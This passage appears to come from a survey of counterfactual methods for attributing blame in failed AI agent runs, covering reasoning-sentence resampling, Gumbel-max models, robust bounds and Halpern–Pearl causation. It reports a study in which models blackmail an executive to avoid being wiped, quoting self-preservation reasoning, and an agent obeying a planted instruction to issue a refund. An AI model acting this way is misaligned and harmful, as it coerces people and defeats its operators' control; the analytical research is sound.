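An investigator may want to know whether a better action would have saved the run, not just whether resampling the same agent would have. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) uses a language model to write three corrected versions of a step and work out what would follow from each. The step's *causal responsibility score* is 1 if any of the three leads to success, and 0 otherwise. In 1,299 failures on mathematics, coding, web search and medical research tasks, the method found a successful correction for 555 (42.7%).

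The score has no control for luck. Suppose the correction changes the courier's "wait" to "wait a little longer", which makes no difference, and the rest of the run plays out afresh. Each attempt succeeds 87.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − 0.125³ = 0.998.

The wait would almost certainly get a score of 1. The placebo replays in Canale and Soulis's test of judges control for this.

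Bonagiri and colleagues say that in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps had a score of 1. A later test in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. The test used 100 failed mathematics runs, with five corrections per step. At least two of the five corrections worked at 615 steps, or about six per run. If correcting any one of six steps can save a run, a score of 1 does little to identify which of them caused the failure.

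The experiment may also make corrections look more successful than they would be in practice. It ran the corrected version only for the coding tasks. For the others, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. People who checked samples of these predictions agreed with 91% of the predicted successes they could judge in the web search tasks and 86% in the medical ones.

The prompt for writing corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer reduced the success rate of corrections from 63% to 41% in web search and from 65% to 59% in medical research. It made almost no difference in mathematics and slightly raised the success rate in coding. In web search, at least, the model seems to have been working backwards from the answer.

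### Resampling sentences of reasoning

Language models often write long reasoning before they act, and the same method can be applied to each sentence of that reasoning. The environment doesn't respond to a sentence of reasoning, so there is no luck to separate from the choice. The change in the model's chance of success from before the sentence to after it is exactly the advantage of writing that sentence.

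In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before that sentence, then compared the final answers with those the model reached after writing it.

A fresh continuation often begins with nearly the same sentence, so it can't show what would happen without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose first sentence had a different meaning, as measured by a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers. In the courier example, this would mean ignoring the 75% of redraws in which the robot takes the bridge again and comparing the bridge (0.9) with the tunnel (0.8).

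They define a sentence's *counterfactual importance* as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the two distributions of final answers. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a sentence that rescued the solution and one that ruined it can get the same score. To tell them apart, an investigator also has to check whether accuracy rose or fell.

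Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence, and calculations had less. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut that gives 20, which is wrong because it counts a leading zero. Its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, declined until sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first. Its accuracy then rose sharply, long before it had calculated anything.

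An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This method misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model can't answer correctly until it has done the conversion. It tends to credit the calculations even where an earlier plan had made them almost inevitable, which is the same mistake as blaming the refund tool for the decision to refund.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle answers the model could reach in several ways, or errors it later corrects. Deleting a sentence may have no effect because the model writes the same idea again two sentences later.

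*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by deleting the idea each time it reappears. The paper calls the number of deletions needed to remove an idea its *resilience*. It measures a sentence's importance using only continuations in which the sentence's idea never comes back.

They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Four models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four deletions. Removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, although an investigator who read them would probably name self-preservation as the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger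 effect on how often they chose it.

The planning result is less informative than it looks. When no blackmail plan appears in a continuation, the model has usually chosen to do something else, so these continuations would contain less blackmail even if the original sentence had no influence. The self-preservation result doesn't have this problem, since a model can easily commit blackmail without mentioning its survival. Macar and colleagues still don't treat it as proof that the models had no self-preservation motive, because a motive can affect a model without appearing in its reasoning.

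They also found that the effect of a replacement sentence depends on its source. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The models often ignored text that didn't fit their reasoning. A correction written by a person or another model could therefore fail to change the outcome even at a step where a different choice by the agent would have.

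Some influences are spread across many sentences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of each solution into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the solution, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many of the model's choices, including how often it stopped to reconsider.

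## Replaying the run with the same chance events

Restarting the courier robot from the fork draws the bridge's condition again, so it doesn't recreate the failed run. To learn whether taking the tunnel would have saved this delivery, an investigator has to change only the robot's decision and keep everything that chance had already settled, including the bridge's closure.

### Infer, change, recompute

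Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, divided the calculation into three steps:

1. *Abduction:* work out from the record what values the noise terms had or, where the record leaves this open, how probable each value is.
2. *Action:* set the decision to the alternative and leave the other equations alone.
3. *Prediction:* solve the equations again, using the noise from step 1.

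The record doesn't show whether the traffic had a gap when the courier robot decided to wait, so the chance of a gap stays at one in ten. If the run is replayed with "wait" changed to "go", the robot crashes nine times out of ten. Otherwise it reaches the fork, where the same internal draw sends it to the same closed bridge (assuming the bridge was already closed by then). A restart with "go" would deliver the parcel 8.75% of the time, but in the replay the chance of delivery is zero, so waiting made no difference to whether the parcel arrived.

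Abduction makes the answer specific to one case. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms for a while. She later dies of breast cancer, and a court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. Survival rates for screened patients don't give this probability, because they don't account for when she died. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, and the scans would have been less likely to save her than if she had died a couple of years later.

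### Three answers for the tunnel

The fork is harder, because the answer depends on whether the tunnel was open on that trip. The stated probabilities are that the bridge is closed 10% of the time and the tunnel 20%. At least three different worlds fit them:

| How the closures are related | Both routes closed | Chance the tunnel was open, given a closed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated repairs close each route | 2% of the time | 0.8 |
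| Every flood that closes the bridge also closes the tunnel | 10% of the time | 0 |
| One repair crew closes one route at a time | Never | 1 |

The answer of 0.8 in the courier example depends on the assumption that closures on the two routes are unrelated. More deliveries couldn't confirm that assumption, because the courier tries only one route per delivery and doesn't find out whether the other was closed.

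*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that several structural causal models can fit the same transition probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. In its example, an action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. The alternative action leads to the same four outcomes with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

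One way to generate such outcomes is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and draw a random point. Outcome 2 occurred, so the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that segment belongs to outcome 3, so outcome 3 would have occurred. If we swap the positions of outcomes 3 and 4 for both actions, outcome 4 would have occurred instead, even though every probability is the same.

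For the courier, other evidence could settle the matter. The best would be a record of whether the tunnel was open at that moment, such as the operator's log or a sighting of another vehicle coming out. Failing that, it would help to know why the bridge was closed, since a flood is more likely than a broken railing to have closed the tunnel too. A history of both routes would also help, because the three worlds differ in how often both are closed at once. In medicine, the equivalent record can't exist, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

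### The Gumbel-max model

Where such evidence is missing, researchers often add an assumption that picks out a single answer. Oberst and Sontag proposed *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome i occurred. Let p be the probabilities under the original action and p′ those under the alternative. The outcome may change from i to j only if

p′(j) / p(j) > p′(i) / p(i).

In words, the result stays the same unless the alternative action makes some other result relatively more likely. This rules out outcome 3 in the ruler example, because outcome 3 becomes less likely while the probability of outcome 2 stays the same.

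Their *Gumbel-max model* is a structural causal model with this property. It gives each possible outcome j its own noise term g(j), drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the outcome with the highest total

log p(j) + g(j).

This method reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws many sets of noise terms, keeps those that produce the observed outcome under the original probabilities p, then replaces p with the counterfactual probabilities p′ and checks which outcome each set produces.

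Taking the tunnel doubles the courier's probability of failure, from 0.1 to 0.2, and cuts the probability of delivery from 0.9 to 0.8. Failure already had the highest total. Its total now rises by 0.69 while delivery's falls by 0.12, so failure still has the highest total. The model therefore implies that the courier would certainly have failed in the tunnel too, which amounts to assuming the flood.

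The answer also depends on how the analyst labels the outcomes, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the data list "stopped at the bridge" and "stopped at the tunnel" separately instead of a single "failed". Being stopped at the tunnel was impossible on the bridge route, so the failed run gives no information about that outcome's noise term. The chance of delivery through the tunnel is then 0.65 instead of 0.

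Haugh and Singal add an objection to stability, using a medical example. Without a treatment, a patient's result is "bad", "better" or "best" with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With it, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose an untreated patient's result was "better", and doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. Stability still allows that this patient's result would have been "bad" with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" relative to that of "bad". Haugh and Singal also show that models other than Gumbel-max satisfy stability, so accepting stability isn't enough to justify choosing Gumbel-max.

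The model has been popular anyway, partly because researchers can add it to any existing table of probabilities. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), for instance, uses it to find sequences of actions that would have led to a better outcome than the observed one.

Oberst and Sontag used counterfactuals more modestly, to find patient charts that a doctor should review. The counterfactuals could serve this purpose even though their conclusions were unreliable. A learned treatment policy for simulated sepsis patients appeared better than the existing one but was actually worse, and the model of the patients left out blood glucose and diabetes. According to the calculation, about 10% of 1,000 observed patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. One patient's chart showed why this was wrong, since the new policy would have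 stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

### Bounds over all the models

Instead of choosing a model, an analyst can calculate the range of answers that the probabilities allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for this. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, and r the probability of the result of interest under the alternative action. With no further assumptions, the chance that the alternative would have produced that result in this run lies between

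max(0, (r − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, r / p).

For the failed delivery, p is 0.1 and r is 0.8. The lower expression gives −1, which is raised to 0, and the upper gives 8, which is capped at 1. The stated probabilities therefore allow any answer from 0 to 1.

Now suppose the bridge had been open and the robot had delivered the parcel. Then p is 0.9, and the chance that the tunnel would also have worked is between 0.78 and 0.89. The bounds are narrower when the observed outcome was likely, so they tend to be wide in incident investigations, because most incidents are unlikely.

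Wide bounds also compound over a long run, so Lally and colleagues narrow them by assuming stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under counterfactual monotonicity, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and seeing that a possible outcome didn't happen can't make it more likely.

The motivation for monotonicity is a case where Gumbel-max looks odd. A system could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting point, it would have moved to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Gumbel-max changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, so state 2 becomes more likely even though it was possible in the original run and didn't occur. Monotonicity keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6.

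For the courier, this reasonable-sounding assumption caps the tunnel's chance at 0.8, which rules out the ordinary case where a single repair crew handles both the bridge and the tunnel, so it can't be closing the tunnel while it works on the bridge. Lally and colleagues let a domain expert drop either assumption, and an expert who knew about the crew should drop this one.

The assumptions narrow the bounds only modestly. In a small grid world with fairly predictable moves, the average width of the bounds was 0.100 with no assumptions, 0.098 with stability and 0.082 with both. In a more random version, the widths were 0.646, 0.638 and 0.552. Committing to Gumbel-max hides this uncertainty. Under the least favorable causal model that fitted the data, policies selected with Gumbel-max earned less than policies selected with the bounds in all five test environments.

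### When the probabilities are estimates

So far the 10% and 20% have been exact, but a real analyst would estimate them from past trips. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a range and calculates bounds that hold for every value in the range and every causal model. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual with at least 90% confidence.

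Suppose we estimate from the courier's logs that the closure rate is between 6% and 16% for the bridge and between 12% and 30% for the tunnel. The ranges overlap, so the tunnel might be the safer route. If the true rates are 16% for the bridge and 12% for the tunnel, stability doesn't imply that the tunnel would have failed, and the chance of delivery is 1 − 0.12/0.16 = 0.25. Even someone who accepts stability can therefore only say that the chance is between 0 and 0.25, not that it is exactly 0.

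More data reduces this uncertainty but not the uncertainty about the causal model. In the more predictable grid world, Lally and colleagues used runs of a poor policy to bound what a better one would have earned, which was actually 333 on average.

| Past runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
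| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

With a million runs, the bounds are 148 points apart. Even with exact probabilities they would be 138 points apart, so more runs cannot close the gap.

The October work then looks for a *minimal robust intervention*, the fewest changed actions that would have brought the expected result up to a chosen threshold under every model consistent with the data. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing a single action would have kept most of the counterfactual runs out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. Changing two would have brought over 60% of them to the goal. The number of decisions at fault therefore depends on whether the outcome being explained is the fire or the failure to reach the goal.

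Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions had to change, an error that would lead investigators to blame too few decisions. No robust intervention exists for the courier, because going at once would certainly have failed and taking the tunnel would have failed in the worst case.

### Sharing random numbers in a simulator

A simulator seems to avoid these problems because its code is a structural causal model that the investigator can rerun with the same random numbers. Engineers call these *common random numbers* and have long used them to compare two designs under identical conditions.

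Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* how easily the method goes wrong. Most programs draw random numbers from one stream, in the order the code uses them. If a changed decision alters that order, a number that determined one event in the original run determines a different event in the replay.

Suppose the courier's simulator closes a route whenever the next number in the stream is below that route's closure rate, which is 0.1 for the bridge and 0.2 for the tunnel. In the failed run the number was 0.07, so the bridge was closed. When the investigator rewinds the simulator and sends the robot to the tunnel, the simulator uses 0.07 again and closes the tunnel. Any number that closes the bridge would also close the tunnel, so the tunnel always fails in this kind of replay. The replay therefore links the two closures, as the flood does, even though the programmer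 may have thought of the routes as unrelated.

Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from a label for the event, such as "tunnel, trip 212". The 0.07 then stays with the bridge, and the tunnel has its own number. An engineer has to build this in before the run, because a recording of a single stream doesn't contain the tunnel's number.

Some researchers try to learn the replay instead. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model that takes what happened and predicts how it would have changed under another action with the same noise. Training is straightforward with pairs of outcomes that share their noise. The method can also learn from unpaired data by running an ordinary predictive model backwards to recover the noise. By Oberst and Sontag's argument, though, unpaired outcomes can't show whether the recovered noise is the right kind.

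Sharing random numbers also makes averages more precise. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) calculates how much each agent contributes to fighting a simulated fire by rerunning the fire without that agent's contribution. It compares shared random draws with independent ones, using 256 pairs of draws per situation. The expected credit is the same either way, and only the variance of the estimate differs. Shared draws therefore only save computation when the goal is to estimate an agent's average contribution, but they can change which step gets the blame when the goal is to explain a single run.

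### An inert step that looks decisive

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this on an artificial chain of four steps, numbered from 0, in which the right answer is known:

- Step 0 is a coin toss with no influence on the outcome.
- Step 1, a retrieval, comes out 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 is another coin toss with no influence.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the result of step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.
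- The outcome is half the result of step 1 plus half the result of step 3.

In the run under study, the retrieval step produced a 1, the tool call copied it, and the outcome was 1. Mahale redraws one step from the agent's own policy and subtracts the actual outcome from the average outcome after the redraw. In the *marginal total effect*, all later steps draw fresh noise, as in Shah's tool. In the *common-random-numbers total effect*, they reuse the noise from the original run.

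| Step | Marginal effect | Effect with the same noise | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The marginal effect scores a coin toss that influences nothing exactly as high as the retrieval, just as it made looking up the order seem as important as the decision to refund. Mahale proves that the coin toss and the retrieval have equal marginal effects in every run of this chain, so more restarts can't tell them apart. Reusing the original run's noise can, because changing the coin toss or the order lookup then leaves the later steps as they were, and both score exactly zero.

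Value drops also assign no responsibility to the inert steps. The expected outcome is 0.5 before step 0 and still 0.5 after it, then 0.95 after the retrieval and 1 after the tool call, so the value changes by 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. An investigator who can restart the run many times but has no record of the random draws can therefore still avoid holding inert steps responsible.

### A decisive step that scores zero

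In one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of what the retrieval returned. Suppose the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call was 0, giving an outcome of 0.5. If we change the retrieval to 0 and keep the noise the same, the tool call flips to 1. The outcome loses half a point through the retrieval and gains half a point through the tool call, so it is still 0.5. The retrieval's effect is therefore zero, even though it influenced the outcome along two paths.

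This happened in 9.74% of 20,000 simulated runs, so an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. Exact cancellation requires the two paths to have equal weight, and Mahale found none at the other five weightings tested. But a near-cancellation would also be misleading. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the retrieval's effect in these runs would be 0.1 in size, rather than the 0.5 in ordinary runs.

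The zero is defensible because a different retrieval would have left the outcome of that run unchanged. But it won't satisfy someone asking what each step contributed. The value changes for the same run show a good retrieval (+0.45) followed by a tool call that undid it (−0.45), which seems closer to what an engineer would want to know.

As with restarts, a step also scores zero if the agent always chooses the same action there, as it would if the tool call copied the retrieval every time. Mahale calls this a missing measurement and wants analysts to report how often the redrawn action differed from the original. An analyst can still force a different action at such a step, as with the courier's wait.

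Mahale also compared the shared-noise effect with Shah's point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step with a detectable effect. The rule picked the tool call in all 60 simulated runs, but the retrieval had the largest shared-noise effect in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible in those 52 runs, because the outcome became fixed at the tool call but the retrieval's own result affected it most. An incident report that names "the cause" without defining the term could point an engineer to the wrong component.

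### Direct and mediated effects

A step can affect the outcome by itself or by changing what later steps do. To separate the two, Mahale changes a step but keeps every later action the same as in the original run. The resulting change in outcome is the *direct effect*. Subtracting it from the shared-noise total effect leaves the *mediated effect*. The retrieval's total effect is −0.50, of which −0.25 is direct and −0.25 is mediated by the tool call.

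For the customer-support agent that obeyed a planted instruction, the decision to refund affects the payment only through the tool call, so its whole effect is mediated. If the agent decides against the refund but the tool call is held fixed, the payment still goes out.

In the example, pinning also makes the agent call the refund tool after deciding against a refund, which it would be unlikely to do. Mahale measures how plausible the pinned actions are. In the four-step chain, when the retrieval changes, the agent would have made the pinned tool call only about one time in ten. Including the cases where the retrieval stays the same makes the average plausibility one half however faithful the tool call is, which hides the problem.

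A step's direct and mediated effects can have opposite signs, which makes the mediated share of the total misleading. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also prompt a later check to raise a flag. In Mahale's numerical version, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" is 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share, but now treats it as undefined in such cases.

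All of these results come from artificial chains. Mahale published a plan for testing the estimators on a working agent but didn't have access to a suitable one.

### Replaying a language model word by word

Unlike the chance events that affect a bridge, a language-model agent's random choices are made by software, so an operator can decide in advance how the software will use its noise and can record that noise.

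Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, replace a model's usual sampler with a Gumbel-max one. At each position, this sampler adds random noise to the log probability of every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total. The software also saves the state of the random number generator at each position. To find what the model would have written if one word had been different, the software changes that word, restores the saved states and generates the text that follows.

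Using the same seed wouldn't be enough to reproduce the same chance events, because the replay starts partway through the text and the random number generator would start at the wrong place in its stream. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem with misaligned snapshots.

Chatzi and colleagues tried replaying the original noise on a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything she loved. They changed her name to Maeve. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence and a half stayed almost the same, but then Maeve wishes for her lost love and he comes back. They also replaced single tokens in two small open-weight models' answers to 2,000 questions. The continuations were closer to the original text with the original noise than with fresh noise.

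If nobody saved the noise, an investigator can infer it from the text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample noise that would have led the model to write exactly what it wrote, then use that noise to generate what an altered model would have written. They found that alterations meant to change one thing, such as the gender of the person in a biography, also changed unrelated parts of the text.

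This brings back the courier's problem, because we can't tell from the text which sampler produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two samplers can have identical probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. They chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice.

Mahale's calculations show how much the method of sharing noise can matter. If two token distributions differ by 0.18 in total variation, meaning 18% of the probability is on different tokens, the best possible method picks the same token from both 82% of the time. Using one shared random number to pick a token from each distribution's cumulative probabilities did so 63% of the time in one case with 32 tokens, but only 0.4% of the time in one with 100,000. So with a realistic vocabulary, a replay can use the same random numbers and still produce almost entirely different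 text.

A simpler difficulty is also that the saved noise is tied to positions in the text. If the changed version has one extra word before a verb, the noise used to pick the verb in the original is now used to pick the word before it. The two runs still formally share their noise, but it is hard to see why this should count as "the same luck".

Recording the sampler's random draws fixes the chance events only on the agent's side. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines what an agent controlling a system would have done and reported if the user had worded the request differently. It puts the agent and its environment into one structural causal model. The agent's equations describe how the software works, but the environment's equations only approximate its behavior and may be wrong.

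### Counterfactuals about meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that tokens are the wrong thing to hold fixed. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion instead, where option 2 is to face the animal. A token-level counterfactual makes "2" more likely because the agent wrote "2" before, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear raises the predicted chance of a reckless one with the lion.

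Their solution is to add a variable for what the action means, such as whether it is cautious or brave. The method then works in three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning ("cautious") and ignore the token that expressed it.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Favor the actions that carry the likely meanings there. For the lion, these are options 1 and 3.

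This method needs only samples from the model, so it works on a hosted model whose internal probabilities are hidden. However, drawing enough samples takes a lot of computation. The meanings can come from an expert's categories or from a second language model that groups the actions.

Pona and colleagues measured how often the most probable meaning changed between the original text and the counterfactual:

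| Task and model | Categories | Abstract method | Token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies with altered gender, GPT2-XL | Professions | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies with altered gender, GPT2-XL | Found by a language model | 12% | 38% |
| Online comments with one changed word, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 5% | 37% |
| Online comments with one changed word, Llama-3.2-1B | Found by a language model | 41% | 67% |

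The differences are large, but they are partly built into the comparison, because the abstract method uses the observed meaning to generate its counterfactuals and the test then checks whether that meaning was preserved. The test doesn't show that the agent would have behaved this way. The paper gives only illustrative examples for decisions in text adventures, the setting closest to an agent's work.

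The answer also depends heavily on how the investigator categorizes the agent's behavior. Suppose the investigator asks what the refund agent would have done if the planted message had asked for a customer's address instead of a refund. If the agent paid because it obeys instructions found in messages, it would probably hand over the address. If it paid because it is generous with refunds, the payment is little evidence of what it would do with an address. The transcript fits both explanations, so the investigator needs other evidence about why the agent paid, such as how it responds to planted instructions that have nothing to do with money.

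## Testing for actual causes when decisions depend on one another

A replay can show that a different decision would have changed the outcome, but it doesn't settle which decisions were causes, because a decision can produce an outcome that something else would have produced anyway. To separate this problem from inferring hidden noise, suppose the investigator knows every chance event in the run, including whether the tunnel was open.

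### The but-for test

A decision is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues, in their 2022 work on actual causes, state the test for a set of decisions X, which may contain only one:

1. The decisions X = x and the outcome E both occurred.
2. For some alternative x′, changing X to x′ prevents E.
3. No smaller set within X meets conditions 1 and 2.

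In symbols, condition 2 is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬E.

M is the structural causal model, u is the noise of this run, the brackets mark an intervention, and ¬E means that the outcome doesn't occur. The whole line means that, in this model and with this noise, changing X to x′ prevents E.

If the tunnel was open when the courier failed, taking the bridge passes the test, because the parcel would have arrived through the tunnel. Waiting doesn't pass, because going at once would also have failed. If the tunnel was closed too, no combination of decisions would have delivered the parcel, so none of the robot's decisions was a but-for cause. The bridge's closure is a but-for cause either way, since the test isn't limited to decisions.

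### Three cases that defeat it

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) goes through the standard counterexamples. In one, a case of *overdetermination*, an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning also strikes. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the test.

In another case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. This is *preemption*, where one decision produces the outcome and prevents a backup from producing it. For example, a coding agent might delete a file an hour before a scheduled cleanup would have deleted it.

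The last case involves an omission. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The natural explanation for the survival is that nobody poisoned the coffee, but the assassin's restraint fails the test because the antidote would have neutralized the poison.

Testing sets of decisions helps only partly. The match and the lightning together are a but-for cause of the fire, which seems fair. But the two throws together are also a but-for cause of the broken bottle, so Billy counts as part of the cause even though his rock never hit the bottle.

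### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that runs the but-for test under a *contingency*, with some other variables held at stated values. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, X = x is an *actual cause* of E if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and E both occurred.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables such that, with W held at the values it actually had, changing X to some x′ prevents E.
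- **AC3:** No smaller set within X meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2 is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬E, where w is the actual value of W. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single decision that passes the but-for test is also an actual cause.

For the bottle, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits as well as whether each child throws. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit first. In the actual run, Billy's rock didn't hit. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whatever the analyst holds fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it.

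The match and the lightning are a cause only together, and Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*. The assassin's restraint and the bodyguard's antidote are also a cause only together. The restraint therefore counts as part of a cause, but so does the antidote, even though it was pointless.

The earlier versions let the analyst set W to values that never occurred. This made the match and the lightning separate causes, but it also produced some odd causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun was a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C hadn't. The 2005 version added a condition that rules this out. Halpern's 2015 version rules it out more simply, by restricting W to its actual values.

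### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different solution for tort law, the law of compensation for harm. He defined a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). The cause must belong to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set must not have been enough without it.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates this into structural equations. A condition is a direct NESS cause if such a set guarantees the outcome through the outcome's own equation. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes connects it to the outcome.

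| Case | But-for, one decision at a time | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match and lightning | Neither | Both together | Each separately |
| Suzy's and Billy's throws | Neither | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| No poison, and an antidote | Neither | Both together | Each separately |

Taking the bridge and the bridge's closure were together enough to make the courier fail, but neither was enough alone. If the model treats the closures as separate conditions, taking the bridge is a NESS cause whether or not the tunnel was open, so an investigator can reach this verdict from the record of the failed run alone.

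The result of the NESS test depends on how finely the analyst divides the conditions. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms is enough to kill them, A's dumping is a cause under the modified definition and B's isn't, although Halpern notes that B would typically count as a contributor in law. NESS gives the same answer as the modified definition if A's 100 kilograms is one condition. If it is five conditions of 20 kilograms each, B's 60 kilograms and one of A's 20-kilogram conditions are just enough to kill the fish, so B's dumping becomes a cause.

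NESS also doesn't require a cause to make a difference. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, so Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing let Billy's rock hit, and that hit broke the bottle. A chain of direct causes therefore connects her not throwing to the broken bottle, and NESS counts it as a cause. Beckers finds this unacceptable and adds a counterfactual condition requiring that some alternative decision would not cause the outcome along the same path or any part of it. If Suzy had thrown, she would have broken the bottle through the variable for whether her rock hits, which is already on that path, so her not throwing no longer counts as a cause.

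### What belongs in the model, and what counts as normal

The modified definition is sensitive to the analyst's choice of variables. Suppose the tunnel was closed on the robot's trip, so the parcel couldn't have arrived. With the equations used so far, no decision caused the failure. But the analyst could add two variables, "stopped at the bridge" and "stopped at the tunnel". The robot took the bridge, so it was not stopped at the tunnel. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and changes the robot's route to the tunnel, the robot delivers the parcel. Taking the bridge now counts as an actual cause, even though the trip is the same.

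Halpern discusses a similar case, in which an engineer switches a train from one track to another and the tracks rejoin further on. If the model includes variables for which track the train took, flipping the switch becomes a cause of the train's arrival. He sometimes defends this sensitivity to the choice of variables, arguing that adding variables for how an outcome came about shows that the analyst cares how it came about. For the train, he appeals to *normality* instead. The verdict relies on a world where the switch is set to the left and the train doesn't take the left track. That world is less normal than what happened, so the analyst should ignore it. The same reasoning applies to a world where a robot drives through a closed tunnel.

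Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that structural equations alone aren't enough to define causation. For example, suppose a forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and a person survives if there is an antidote or no poison. The two equations have the same form, but most people would call the match a cause of the fire and wouldn't call the antidote a cause of survival. A definition based only on the equations can't match both judgments.

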